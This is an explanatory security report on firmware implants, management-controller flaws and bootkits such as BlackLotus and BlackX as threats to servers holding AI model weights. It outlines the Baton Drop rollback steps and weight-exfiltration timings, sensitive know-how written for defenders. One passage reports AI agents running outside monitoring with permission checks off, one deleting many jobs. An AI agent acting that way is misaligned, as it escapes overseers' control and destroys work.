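# Firmware and Bootkit Attacks on AI Infrastructure

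## What runs beneath the operating system of a GPU server

Firmware is software stored in a chip on the hardware, and it runs before or beside the operating system. Every server needs it to start. Attackers can hide code in firmware, or in the small programs on disk that load the operating system, and security companies have found such code on victims' machines. Servers that train and run AI models face the same attacks, but most of the published evidence about those servers comes from laboratory demonstrations, scans of exposed machines and expert judgement.

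After a break-in, an operator may wipe the server's disk, install Linux from a clean copy and change the passwords. The intruder can still get back in if their code is stored in a flash chip on the motherboard, because the installer does not write to that chip. *LoJax*, a 2018 paper from the Slovak security company ESET, describes an implant of this kind that was used in real attacks and could survive both a Windows reinstall and a new hard drive.

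### From mains power to a running model

NVIDIA's DGX servers are a convenient example because NVIDIA publishes lists of their firmware. A DGX B200 holds eight GPUs, and its list in NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* has about two dozen entries, including the motherboard, power supplies, drives, GPUs and the switches that connect the GPUs. The list for the previous generation, in NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, is nearly the same. These lists don't include the main network cards. NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* covers ten of those, two of which are themselves small computers, each with 16 processor cores and 32 GB of memory.

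When someone plugs the server in, the baseboard management controller (BMC) starts first. This is a small, separate computer on the motherboard for running the server remotely. It has its own processor, memory, flash chip and user accounts, and usually its own copy of Linux. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, says in a joint notice with the National Security Agency that it works separately from the operating system and firmware, even when the system is shut down. It runs for as long as there is mains power, and Moore, in *Lights Out*, a 2026 talk on the security of these controllers, calls it "an always-on server attached to your server". An administrator can log in to it from another building, switch the server on or off, see its screen, type at its keyboard, give it a disk image to boot from and replace its firmware.

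The main processor stays off until somebody presses the power button or the controller switches it on. It then runs the UEFI firmware, the standard code that initialises a server's hardware and starts its operating system. This firmware is stored in the SPI flash, a chip soldered to the motherboard. Schneier on Security's *BlackLotus Malware Hijacks Windows Secure Boot Process* (2023) notes that this makes it hard to inspect or patch. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) divides the start-up into six phases, the first four of which are run by firmware. The first two bring up the processor and memory and set up the signature checks. The third loads drivers for storage, graphics and networking, and may also run small programs stored on the devices themselves. The network cards in a DGX carry one of these programs for network boot (PXE), which starts a server with software fetched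 over the network instead of from its disk. In the fourth phase, the firmware picks a partition to start from.

After that, software on the disk takes over. The boot loader, stored on a small dedicated partition called the EFI system partition, loads the Linux kernel.

Meanwhile, the GPUs start on their own. Each Hopper or Blackwell GPU (the generations in the H100 and B200) contains a security processor that runs as soon as the GPU has power, from read-only memory that nobody can change. By the time Linux loads the NVIDIA driver, this processor has finished starting. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver then sends it the location of the next piece of firmware with a hash and a signature. The security processor checks the signature and starts that firmware, which then checks and starts the program that manages the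 GPU. Once the GPUs are running, the serving software can copy the model's weights into their memory.

That management program ships with the driver as files on the server's disk, so a reinstall replaces it, according to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*. Other GPU firmware, the VBIOS, is stored in flash memory next to the GPU. On the H100, a separate chip guards that flash. NVIDIA calls it an external root of trust, meaning a hardware component that checks firmware but has to be trusted without being checked itself. According to an answer in the NVIDIA developer-forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, this chip starts first and controls updates to the flash. It checks the security processor's firmware, and the GPU's read-only code then checks it again. NVIDIA puts chips of the same kind beside the management controller,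 the UEFI firmware and the switches between GPUs. On the older Ampere GPUs, the checking code was in the VBIOS itself, as the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* describes.

### Where the code sits and what removes it

The table follows the start-up order where possible. The columns on storage, checks and rewriting rely mainly on manufacturers' documentation and describe the intended design. The last three columns are mostly inferred from where the code sits. The evidence is stronger for the UEFI firmware and the management controller, where investigators have found implants in use that survived a reinstall.

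| Code | Where it sits | What checks it | Who can rewrite it | Does a reinstall remove malicious code? | Does a new disk? | Does a firmware update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller firmware | Its own flash chip | A root-of-trust chip on DGX; varies elsewhere | The controller's administrators; on some models, root on the host | No | No | Usually, if the update really happens |
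| UEFI firmware | SPI flash | A root-of-trust chip on DGX; varies elsewhere | The management controller; root on the host if write protection is off or faulty | No | No | Usually, if it covers every copy |
| Secure Boot keys and settings | SPI flash | Signatures on changes to the keys | Holders of the signing keys; anyone who can use the UEFI setup menu | No | No | Not reliably; restoring factory keys is a separate step |
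| Network card firmware | Flash on the card | The card, if it supports signed firmware | Root on the host, with the maker's tool | No | No | Only the card's own update |
| Drive firmware | A chip in the drive | The drive; varies by maker | The management controller on DGX; often root on the host | No | Yes | Only the drive's own update |
| Boot loader | EFI system partition | Secure Boot | Root on the host | Usually, if the installer reformats that partition | Yes | No |
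| Linux kernel and drivers | Main disk partition | The boot loader, then the kernel | Root on the host | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPU firmware in flash (VBIOS) | Flash beside the GPU | A root-of-trust chip, then the GPU | The management controller; on some servers, root on the host | No | No | Usually |
| GPU management firmware (GSP) | Files on the disk | The GPU | Root on the host, but the GPU rejects a file that fails the check | Yes | Yes | No; it comes with the driver |

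On a DGX, the management controller and the UEFI firmware each have two flash partitions, and NVIDIA's instructions include a separate step that copies the new version to the second one. An operator who skips that step leaves the old version there. Updating all the components one after another takes about an hour and a half per machine, plus five or six minutes with the power supplies unplugged.

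A larger problem is that the controller carries out most of these updates, including those for the UEFI firmware, the GPU tray, the drives and the TPM (a security chip). It also reports its own version. Moore cites a 2021 implant, found in use on HPE servers, that faked its own upgrade and stayed in place. A success message from a controller that may be compromised is therefore weak evidence that an update happened. Signature checks on the other chips limit what a compromised controller can install on them, and some devices refuse to return to an older version. *Part II* of a study of hardware controls for AI chips (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes both protections and a way to bypass the signature check, in which someone with physical access disturbs the chip's voltage during the check.

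Flaws also add entries to the "who can rewrite it" column. According to the public record reproduced in Vulners' *CVE-2022-42275*, a flaw in DGX servers with older controller firmware let software on the host write to the host's SPI flash through the controller, without logging in to the controller and bypassing Secure Boot protections. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports a laboratory demonstration in which the company's researchers took over a controller, used it to write to the host's SPI flash and switched Secure Boot off.

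### Secure Boot blocks, measured boot records

Secure Boot is the UEFI feature that blocks boot software without a trusted signature. Each program in the boot chain checks the next one before running it.

The firmware keeps one list of certificates and hashes that it accepts and another, the revocation list (also called dbx), of those it must no longer accept. It checks each boot program against the revocation list first and blocks the program if it finds a match. Otherwise, the program runs only if it matches an entry on the accepted list. Separate keys, which are not used to check boot programs, protect the lists from unauthorized changes. A change to either list must be signed with a key exchange key or the machine's single platform key. Only the platform key can approve a change to the key exchange keys.

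After the firmware has checked the boot loader, the boot loader has to check the kernel, and the kernel may then check its drivers. Linux usually adds a small signed program called shim to this chain so that Secure Boot machines can start Linux and other software not signed directly by Microsoft. Shim has its own lists of accepted and rejected keys, so a Linux distributor does not need Microsoft's signature on every kernel. If any program in the chain runs the next one without a proper check, everything after it is unprotected, and the machine may still report that Secure Boot is on.

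Secure Boot also does not check the code in SPI flash that performs its first checks, so an implant there can skip them. A root-of-trust chip is meant to close this gap. Even on a healthy machine, the checks can be incomplete, because some servers skip checks on frequently used or unchanged device drivers to start faster, according to NSA. Operators also sometimes have to turn Secure Boot off. On one GPU server, it prevents the operating system from updating the GPUs' root-of-trust chip, and Dell's *PowerEdge* support page gives disabling Secure Boot as the remedy.

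Measured boot does not stop anything. It keeps a record of what ran, in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that is either a separate part or built into a larger one such as the processor. Before a piece of start-up code runs, the code already running computes its hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and sends that to the TPM. The TPM never just stores the fingerprint. It combines it with the value already in one of its registers:

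new value = hash(old value followed by new fingerprint)

The final value therefore depends on every piece of code and the order in which the pieces ran. Malware that starts later can add to the record but cannot remove what is already there.

NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) calls the TPM "an observer by design". If a malicious boot loader runs, the TPM stores its fingerprint in a register, but the server still boots. A person or program has to read the record and act on it. Disk encryption comes closest to enforcement, because the TPM can withhold the decryption key when the registers hold unexpected values. In attestation, another machine requests a signed copy of the record. Both methods require knowing which values are good, and in 2024 few vendors published them.

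Some administrators confuse Secure Boot with the TPM. NSA warns that a working TPM or an encrypted disk does not mean that Secure Boot is on, because both can operate without it.

### Bootkits, firmware implants and rootkits

An ordinary rootkit hides inside a running operating system, often by altering the kernel. It starts with or after the kernel, and a clean reinstall removes it.

A bootkit is malware that runs during start-up, before the operating system. The disk-based kind consists of new or altered files on the EFI system partition. MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, describes bootkits on UEFI machines the same way. A firmware implant is malicious code written into a device's firmware chip, so wiping the disk does not remove it. An implant in the UEFI firmware is also a bootkit, since it runs before the operating system, whereas an implant in the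 management controller runs on a separate computer. Security writers also use these terms loosely. ESET called the firmware implant it reported in 2018 a rootkit, and Help Net Security's *ESET researchers analyze first UEFI bootkit for Linux systems* calls a disk-based bootkit an advanced rootkit.

An attacker choosing between a disk-based bootkit and a firmware implant is mostly choosing between less effort and better concealment. According to ESET's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023), a disk-based bootkit has almost the same powers as a firmware implant and does not have to defeat the write protections on the SPI flash, but its files are on an ordinary partition that an investigator can easily inspect. The Linux bootkit, a proof of concept that ESET does not believe anyone has deployed, could be undone by moving the original boot loader back to its old place. It would not have started on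 a machine with default Secure Boot settings.

A disk-based bootkit can also change the firmware's settings. Microsoft describes one that adds the attacker's key to the list of keys that shim accepts. That list is stored in the SPI flash, so replacing the disk removes the bootkit's files but not the key.

Most of these attacks need administrator rights first. On Linux, it normally takes root to write to the EFI system partition, run the network cards' update tool or reach the management controller from inside the server. Most of the 123 controller flaws that Moore confirmed, across 31 vendors, require a valid login. An attacker with that access already controls the server or its controller, so these techniques are seldom used to break in. They usually give the attacker a good chance of keeping control after the clean-up. Some of the worst exceptions involve the management controller. Moore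 also found four chains of flaws, in three vendors' software, that give administrator access to anyone who can reach the controller over the network.

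## Why servers holding proprietary models are attractive targets

An intruder with root on a GPU server can already copy the model running on it, and compromising the firmware doesn't make that model any easier to read. Firmware access is worth the extra work when the intruder wants something that takes a long time to collect, or expects the operator to find them and clean up the server.

### What an intruder could gain

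The obvious target is the weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. An attacker who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The attacker still needs the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model, which the report put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Root access is enough to make one quick copy. Firmware access helps if the attacker has to copy the weights out slowly, or also wants the next model that the server loads.

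A lasting foothold is worth more on a server that runs a proprietary model, because customers' prompts and the model's answers keep arriving. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) counts both among the assets that a developer has to protect. One reason is distillation, in which an adversary trains an imitation on a model's answers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, makes this harder by replacing the model's reasoning with a summary, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's account of a company document. An implant on the server could in principle collect the reasoning before the summary replaces it. This is an inference from how such a service works, not an observed attack, but the amount of data involved is small enough to make it plausible. Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation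 attack starts at roughly 10,000 transcripts, which would total less than a terabyte unless they averaged at least 100 MB each.

Training code and research methods are smaller still. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. They are also scattered across code repositories, documents, chat messages and people's memories. A GPU server holds whatever code its current job needs, and an intruder with root access can copy it in moments. An implant adds little unless the intruder wants to follow the research as it develops.

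Some attackers only want the computing time. RAND cites a campaign that exploited flaws in Ray, a framework many leading AI companies use to run AI workloads, to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. The miners needed only those flaws. Mining also keeps processors busy and uses electricity, so it can be noticed even if the code is hidden. Compromising firmware could mainly help a miner get back in after a reinstall or, on rented physical servers, possibly stay when the next customer arrives.

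Attackers may also want to sabotage a model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) lists slower responses, floods of false alarms and lower accuracy among an attacker's possible aims, and notes that someone with access can edit the model's parameters directly. Root access is enough for that too, but concealment probably matters more for sabotage than for theft, because an altered model is useful to the attacker only while its owner trusts it. RAND recommends comparing the software in use with a protected reference copy. An implant that starts before the operating system could, in principle, pass this check by leaving the file on disk clean and changing the copy in memory.

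### Where the weights lie unencrypted

Encrypting stored weights should make a disk stolen on its own useless to the thief. Even RAND's lowest security level includes this encryption, and the next level up keeps the keys in a dedicated key management system. But the server has to decrypt the model to run it. The serving software typically reads the file into host memory and copies it to the GPUs, where the weights stay for as long as the model runs. Thiergart and colleagues call the GPUs' computing cores attractive targets for physical attack because sensitive data must be unencrypted there during computation.

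The table shows what an attacker at each layer could plausibly access. It is based on how servers start and load a model, not on a known theft.

| Where the weights are | Usual state | From the boot loader | From the UEFI firmware | From the management controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted, if the operator follows standard practice | Yes, once the running system has the key | Yes, once the running system has the key | Perhaps the encrypted file, but not easily the key |
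| Host memory, while loading | Usually unencrypted | Yes, by altering the kernel | Yes, by altering the kernel | On some servers directly; otherwise by taking over the host first |
| GPU memory, while running | Usually unencrypted | Yes, through the altered kernel and GPU driver | Yes, through the altered kernel and GPU driver | Indirectly, by taking over the host first |

Malicious code in the boot loader or the UEFI firmware can change the kernel as it loads. The altered kernel can then read host memory, capture the decryption key when the server fetches it, and use the GPU driver to copy data from the GPUs. Secure Boot should stop an unsigned boot loader from running. A key service can also require attestation and withhold the key if the server's boot record has changed. Neither protection helps much against an attacker who gains root access after the server has booted normally.

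The management controller does not normally need to handle the model, and its access to host memory varies between servers. Even where it has no such access, an attacker can use it to restart the host from their own disk image, though this interrupts the service and somebody may notice.

Confidential computing, which isolates data from the server's administrators, would close much of this gap. But Thiergart and colleagues note that isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depends on the main processor.

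An attacker may not need to compromise any of these layers. In January 2024 researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read another's GPU memory on the same machine, possibly including weights. Weights are also seldom stored only on the server that runs the model. RAND warns about forgotten training checkpoints and copies researchers made for temporary use, which the security team may not know about.

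### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Weights are unusual among trade secrets in being enormous. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB, and the time needed to send it out is simple to calculate:

time in seconds = (parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ bits per second

At 1 Gbit/s, that comes to 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 Mbit/s, it is about 9.3 days.

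A thief may not need all of the weights. RAND notes that models still perform decently with their weights rounded to 4 bits, which halves the volume here. Many large models are also divided into "experts", only some of which run at a time, and RAND thinks that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It advises defenders to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the file. The last column below combines the two savings, giving a copy one eighth of the original size.

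| Outgoing speed | Full copy (1 TB) | 4-bit copy (500 GB) | A quarter of the 4-bit copy (125 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 28 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 46 days | 12 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 1.3 years | 116 days |
| 13 kbit/s (5% of the full copy per year) | 20 years | 10 years | 2.5 years |

In the top row, the thief can finish overnight and doesn't need an implant. Egress limits, which cap how much data can leave, make the theft take longer, as in the lower rows. Anthropic announced preliminary egress limits in May 2025 that detect and block unusual outgoing traffic. The company expects the limits to become tight enough that an attacker would struggle to get the weights out before anyone noticed, even with most other systems compromised.

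The bottom row shows the cap that RAND gives as an example for defending against state groups. Hardware enforces the cap, for instance through cables with limited bandwidth, and it applies to all connections out of the protected area combined. It holds no matter how deeply an attacker has compromised the server, because malicious firmware on the motherboard cannot make a slow cable faster. But it must include the management controller's network, which an operator could easily forget when thinking about the model's normal traffic.

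Persistence matters most for the transfers in the middle of the table. A server may well restart during a nine-day transfer. Over three months, its operator will probably install updates and may reinstall the system, and an implant that survives this can resume the transfer. Even a patient attacker would struggle with the slower transfers further down, because the developer will probably retire the model long before a 20-year transfer finishes, and pieces from different versions may not fit together. The shorter times in the last column are the reason for RAND's large safety margin.

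For researchers who need to run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests a looser limit of 1 GB a month each, with perhaps 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 would need 20 months to extract the full terabyte but only two and a half months for the 125 GB copy. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive.

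### Attackers, security levels and where developers stand

Thiergart et al. and Brass-Gershovich et al. both build on RAND's 2024 framework, which is based mostly on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 in its conclusion), including national security officials, security staff from frontier AI companies and insider-threat specialists, then compiled a list of 38 ways to steal model weights. It included a method if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

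The experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker. A score roughly represents the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic security. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. They agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but much less about states, supply chains and physical access.

The methods fall into nine categories: running unauthorized code, using stolen credentials, breaking the access control system, bypassing it, using attacks specific to AI, gaining unusual access to data or networks (such as through wiretaps), gaining physical access, attacking the supply chain, and recruiting or pressuring people. Each class of attacker has a matching security level, which includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

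| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures for firmware and hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Recent devices with a root of trust, such as a TPM |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or opportunistic attempts | Security updates within 21 days on production systems, including firmware |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Critical updates within 7 days, including firmware; no sharing of weight servers with other organisations |
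| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Source-code audits of all hardware; output limits enforced in hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier; mathematical verification of key components |

RAND's list of 38 attack methods has no separate category for firmware. RAND mentions PixieFail, a set of flaws in widely used UEFI network code, as an example of a known problem that some manufacturers had not yet fixed. It lists stolen firmware-signing keys under breaking the access control system, a method it thinks probably only very well-resourced attackers could use. It lists firmware flaws in Gigabyte's products under supply chain attacks. In discussing SL4, RAND calls network cards and GPUs "a particularly large gap" in hardware auditing. None of the 38 methods is specifically a firmware implant,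 so RAND's scores do not give a probability for one.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The 2026 draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues is meant to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. The standard is designed to defend against an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for several years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Firmware implants are well within such an attacker's capabilities.

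AI developers do not claim to be safe from attackers like this. Anthropic said in 2025 that its more than 100 security controls for model weights mainly addressed sophisticated non-state attackers. According to ai.rud.is, its August 2026 report still does not claim protection against sophisticated insiders or governments that use new chains of unknown flaws, and it states that no frontier AI developer, including Anthropic, can currently stop them. That statement is more reliable about Anthropic than about its competitors, and the company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness. The report lists ten controls for protecting weights, and the public version redacts caveats on six of them.

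In its 2026 study of algorithmic insights, RAND writes that most frontier developers might already have the measures at its lower security levels. Those measures protect against more ordinary attackers, who are also the least likely to attack firmware.

### The cheaper routes

Most thieves have easier ways to steal a model than attacking firmware. A firmware attack usually requires administrator rights and code that suits the particular hardware, and a mistake can leave the server unable to start. By comparison, RAND found a phishing service that gets past multifactor authentication for $400 a month and a USB cable with a hidden remote-control chip for $180. A previously unknown software flaw costs between $10,000 and $2.5 million. Insiders may already have the access they need, and RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

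AI developers also run a lot of other people's software. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Opening one of these models could run the attacker's code. Smith and Ingram also argue that ordinary hacking of this kind is often more practical than the mathematical attacks common in the academic literature, if the attacker can get into the system.

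Some thieves can buy access to a model as customers instead of breaking in, then use distillation to train an imitation on its answers. The imitation may be good enough for them. Recovering the actual weights from a model's answers is harder. Researchers have recovered one component, the embedding matrix, from several OpenAI models this way, but RAND's experts disagreed about how far the method could go, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

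An intruder may not even need a firmware implant to stay hidden. ai.rud.is recounts an incident from Anthropic's August 2026 report in which AI agents ran outside the company's monitoring, with permission checks switched off, on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff found out because one agent deleted many jobs. This was apparently an accident, but an intruder with the same access could have gone unnoticed without touching the firmware.

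The known cases fit this argument well. RAND counts one or arguably two leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about Meta's language model in 2023 and an unreleased Mistral model in January 2024. It does not mention firmware in either case. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got into Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA through targeted phishing, hijacked phone numbers and similar methods. In late 2022 someone planted a malicious package in a test version of PyTorch, a standard AI programming library. According to Smith and Ingram, the package collected usernames, system settings and files from people's home directories.

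In the most recent case, ai.rud.is reports that contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a data collection platform in April 2026 to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. With the key, they could use Mythos Preview, a restricted model, for about two weeks without having to steal it. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had reached the weights or customer data.

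These cases are good evidence that simple methods work, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones, because they include only attacks that came to light. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the most advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. A successful firmware implant on an AI server could easily be missing from the list above.

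The cost argument is also weaker for states. RAND notes that they build tools once and use them many times, so another operation costs far less than the first. An agency that already has an implant for a common server model might spend little more to use it on an AI company. Using the implant would still risk exposing it, which is a reason to save it for targets where the agency expects to stay for a long time. Firmware attacks on AI servers therefore look like a method for a few patient, well-funded groups that have already broken in by cheaper means.

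That could change as AI companies block easier methods. In its August 2026 report, again according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects stricter customer checks and defences against distillation to make stealing the weights more attractive. It also expects more places to attack as new computing capacity comes online at providers with uneven security. The distillation defences reduced what an imitator gained in coding and hacking tests, with mixed results in biology, but Anthropic calls them "not yet highly robust" against attempts to get around them.

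## Bootkits that replace the boot loader

An attacker with administrator rights can replace the boot loader without touching a firmware chip, but Secure Boot should then block the replacement.

Some bootkits work only when Secure Boot is off. ESPecter, which ESET described in October 2021, altered the Windows boot manager (Microsoft's boot loader), which broke the file's signature. ESET found it on a compromised machine alongside a component that logged keystrokes and stole documents, and traced ESPecter's origins to 2012.

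In March 2023, ESET confirmed that a bootkit called BlackLotus could bypass Secure Boot. Some specialists had thought bootkits were obsolete as Secure Boot spread. One researcher at the firmware security company Binarly, who had co-written a book about bootkits, had expected attackers to move on to firmware implants, but admitted that month to being wrong.

The five bootkits below all sit on the EFI system partition. Attackers have used three of them, all against Windows.

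| Bootkit | Made public | Target | How it deals with Secure Boot | Used in attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPecter | October 2021 | Windows | Needs it switched off | Yes, apparently for spying |
| BlackLotus | On sale from October 2022, confirmed March 2023 | Windows | Brings an old Windows boot manager | Yes, though ESET found few samples |
| Bootkitty | November 2024 | Linux | Needs it off, or the attacker's key already accepted | No known attack |
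| HybridPetya | September 2025 | Windows | One version brings a flawed recovery program with a valid signature | ESET had seen none when it published |
| BlackX | October 2026 | Windows | Brings an old Windows boot manager | Yes, in early 2026 |

### How an old boot loader gets past Secure Boot

Secure Boot does not normally check whether a signed boot program is the newest version. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in the Windows boot manager, the update replaces the copy on the disk, but older copies still have valid signatures. An attacker can replace the fixed version with an older, vulnerable one, which is called a rollback attack.

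BlackLotus and BlackX both rely on Baton Drop (CVE-2022-21894), a logic error in the Windows boot manager that Microsoft fixed in January 2022. According to Packet Storm's *Stealthy UEFI Malware Bypassing Secure Boot Enabled By Unpatchable Windows Flaw*, an attacker can use it to remove Secure Boot's functions from the start-up sequence, and also to get the keys for BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. In outline, the attack goes like this:

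1. The attacker, who is already an administrator, copies an old boot manager and some supporting files to the disk and restarts the machine.
2. The firmware finds a valid Microsoft signature and no match on the revocation list, so it runs the old boot manager.
3. The supporting files trigger the flaw. Secure Boot stops enforcing its rules for the rest of that start-up, and the attacker's own program runs.
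4. This program adds the attacker's signing key to the list of keys that shim accepts.
5. On every later start, the firmware runs a genuine copy of shim, and shim runs the bootkit because its signature matches the attacker's key.

The keys in the fourth step are called Machine Owner Keys, and they let people approve their own boot software. Normally someone has to confirm a new key at the keyboard during start-up, but code that already runs before the operating system can write the key to the list directly.

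The attacker therefore needs the flaw only once. After that, every signature check succeeds and Secure Boot still shows as on. Blocking the old boot manager protects against a new bootkit installation but doesn't remove a bootkit that is already there.

### BlackLotus

Criminals advertised BlackLotus on hacking forums from October 2022. It cost $5,000, and Packet Storm gives the price of an update as $200. At first it wasn't clear whether the product was real. Help Net Security's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit disables Windows security mechanisms* (2023) describes how ESET confirmed that it was. In late 2022, ESET's security software detected a few copies of a small downloader. Code patterns in those copies led its researchers to six installers, from which they reconstructed the whole attack. BlackLotus worked on Windows 11 with every update installed.

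BlackLotus switches off BitLocker, the Defender antivirus program and a Windows feature that keeps unapproved code out of the kernel. Leaving BitLocker on might have exposed the bootkit, because the TPM could have withheld the decryption key. BlackLotus then loads a kernel driver and a program that fetches further malware from the attacker's server. ESET checked the sellers' advertised claims against the code and confirmed that the bootkit is protected against removal. The driver keeps the bootkit's files on the EFI system partition open and crashes Windows if anything closes them.

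Some of the installers stop if the computer's regional settings are for Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Armenia, Kazakhstan or Moldova. Malware sellers from the region often add such a check, probably to avoid trouble with local police, but it is easy to fake and is weak evidence of who the buyers were.

ESET found few samples of BlackLotus, so it thought few groups had started using the bootkit. Martin Smolár, who led the investigation, worried that this would change quickly if criminal gangs with large botnets got hold of it. But the best-documented successor appeared in a spying campaign.

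### BlackX

In October 2026 the Russian security company Kaspersky published *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop*, an analysis of a bootkit that resembles BlackLotus. Attackers had used the bootkit early that year against diplomatic organisations in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan. Kaspersky attributes the campaign with medium confidence to APT41, a hacking group linked to China.

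The attackers installed BlackX after they had broken into the organisations' networks and obtained administrator rights, by a method that Kaspersky has not disclosed (The Hacker News, *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations*, 2026). They copied two files to each machine, an installer and an encrypted container. According to Antipov's *Хакеры воскресили опаснейший буткит BlackLotus. Новый BlackX научился обходить защиту Windows* (2026), the advantage of using two files is that the installer alone contains hardly anything suspicious, and the working parts are unreadable without a decryption key that the attackers supply when they start the installer. The installer puts its files on the Windows partition and the EFI system partition, then exploits Baton Drop, much as BlackLotus did, to add the attackers' key.

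After getting past Secure Boot, BlackX loads a driver into the Windows kernel to blind security software. Antivirus programs register with Windows to be notified when a process starts or a program changes the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. The driver cancels those notifications and tampers with the event log that many security tools read. TecnoAndroid's *BlackX, il bootkit UEFI che aggira Secure Boot con Baton Drop* reports that some of these routines run only on machines with Kaspersky or Avast products. Anyone who tries to open the bootkit's files gets the Windows Calculator instead.

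The driver carried a signature from a Chinese organisation, Wenjiang District Mingyu Network Technology Service Studio. The certificate had been revoked by the time Kaspersky examined the driver. The signature is weak evidence about who wrote BlackX, because attackers often steal or buy signing certificates.

Kaspersky also found two spying tools that BlackX can install. One is a remote-control program that receives commands through Google Drive, OneDrive or Yandex Disk, so its traffic looks like ordinary use of cloud storage. It can upload and download files and run extra modules. The other, OxiDLLRunner, is a library that downloads plug-ins from the attackers' server. The attackers start it with a legitimate program disguised as Google Update. Both tools can run after Windows has started, and the bootkit is there to ensure that no security product is monitoring the system when they do.

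In the attack that Kaspersky describes, its software blocked the attempt to switch it off, and the spyware that would have come next was not installed, according to CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» обнаружила кибератаки на диппредставительства в Центральной Азии* (2026), which reports the company's own statement about a product it sells. The bootkit had already got past Secure Boot, so the last defence was a program running inside the operating system that the bootkit had loaded. Kaspersky learns about attacks largely from computers that run its products, and the outcome on a machine without them could have been different.

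### Where the attackers got BlackLotus's methods

The Hacker News reports that BlackLotus's source code was never public, while TecnoAndroid reports that part of it leaked in July 2023. Both can be right if The Hacker News means the complete code. Kaspersky compared the leaked code with BlackLotus samples and with BlackX, and found sections in both the samples and BlackX that were missing from the leak. The attackers therefore could not have built BlackX from the leaked code alone. Kaspersky concludes that they either reverse-engineered BlackLotus or bought the source code.

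This is good evidence that the developers had access to more than the leak, but it doesn't show which of the two routes they took. A state-backed group would have the resources for either. Georgy Kucherin, one of the Kaspersky researchers, told CNews that such groups rarely borrow code or ideas directly from other attackers. If he is right, BlackX is unusual, and a sign that a group can now get a working bootkit without inventing one.

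### Why fully updated machines were still open

Kaspersky's researchers first assumed that the victims had neglected their updates, but found that every update was installed, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows aggiornato ma ancora vulnerabile*.

Microsoft's 2022 fix corrected the Windows boot manager but didn't add the vulnerable versions to the revocation list, so the firmware still accepted them. For this reason, NSA's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* warned administrators in 2023 not to consider the threat fully remediated. According to Packet Storm, hundreds of vulnerable boot loaders were still in use, and revoking them would probably have stopped millions of devices from working. The firmware's flash chip also has limited space for the revocation list, which makes it hard to block that many files one by one.

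Microsoft chose to replace the certificate behind them instead. The old boot managers all depend on one called Windows Production PCA 2011. UA.News' *BlackX bootkit bypassed Secure Boot on fully updated Windows* dates the new certificate to May 2023, and the means of revoking the old one to the following year. Microsoft lists four changes that a machine needs:

- the new certificate on the firmware's accepted list
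- a boot manager signed with the new certificate
- the 2011 certificate on the revocation list
- a minimum boot manager version stored in the firmware, which helps to block later rollbacks

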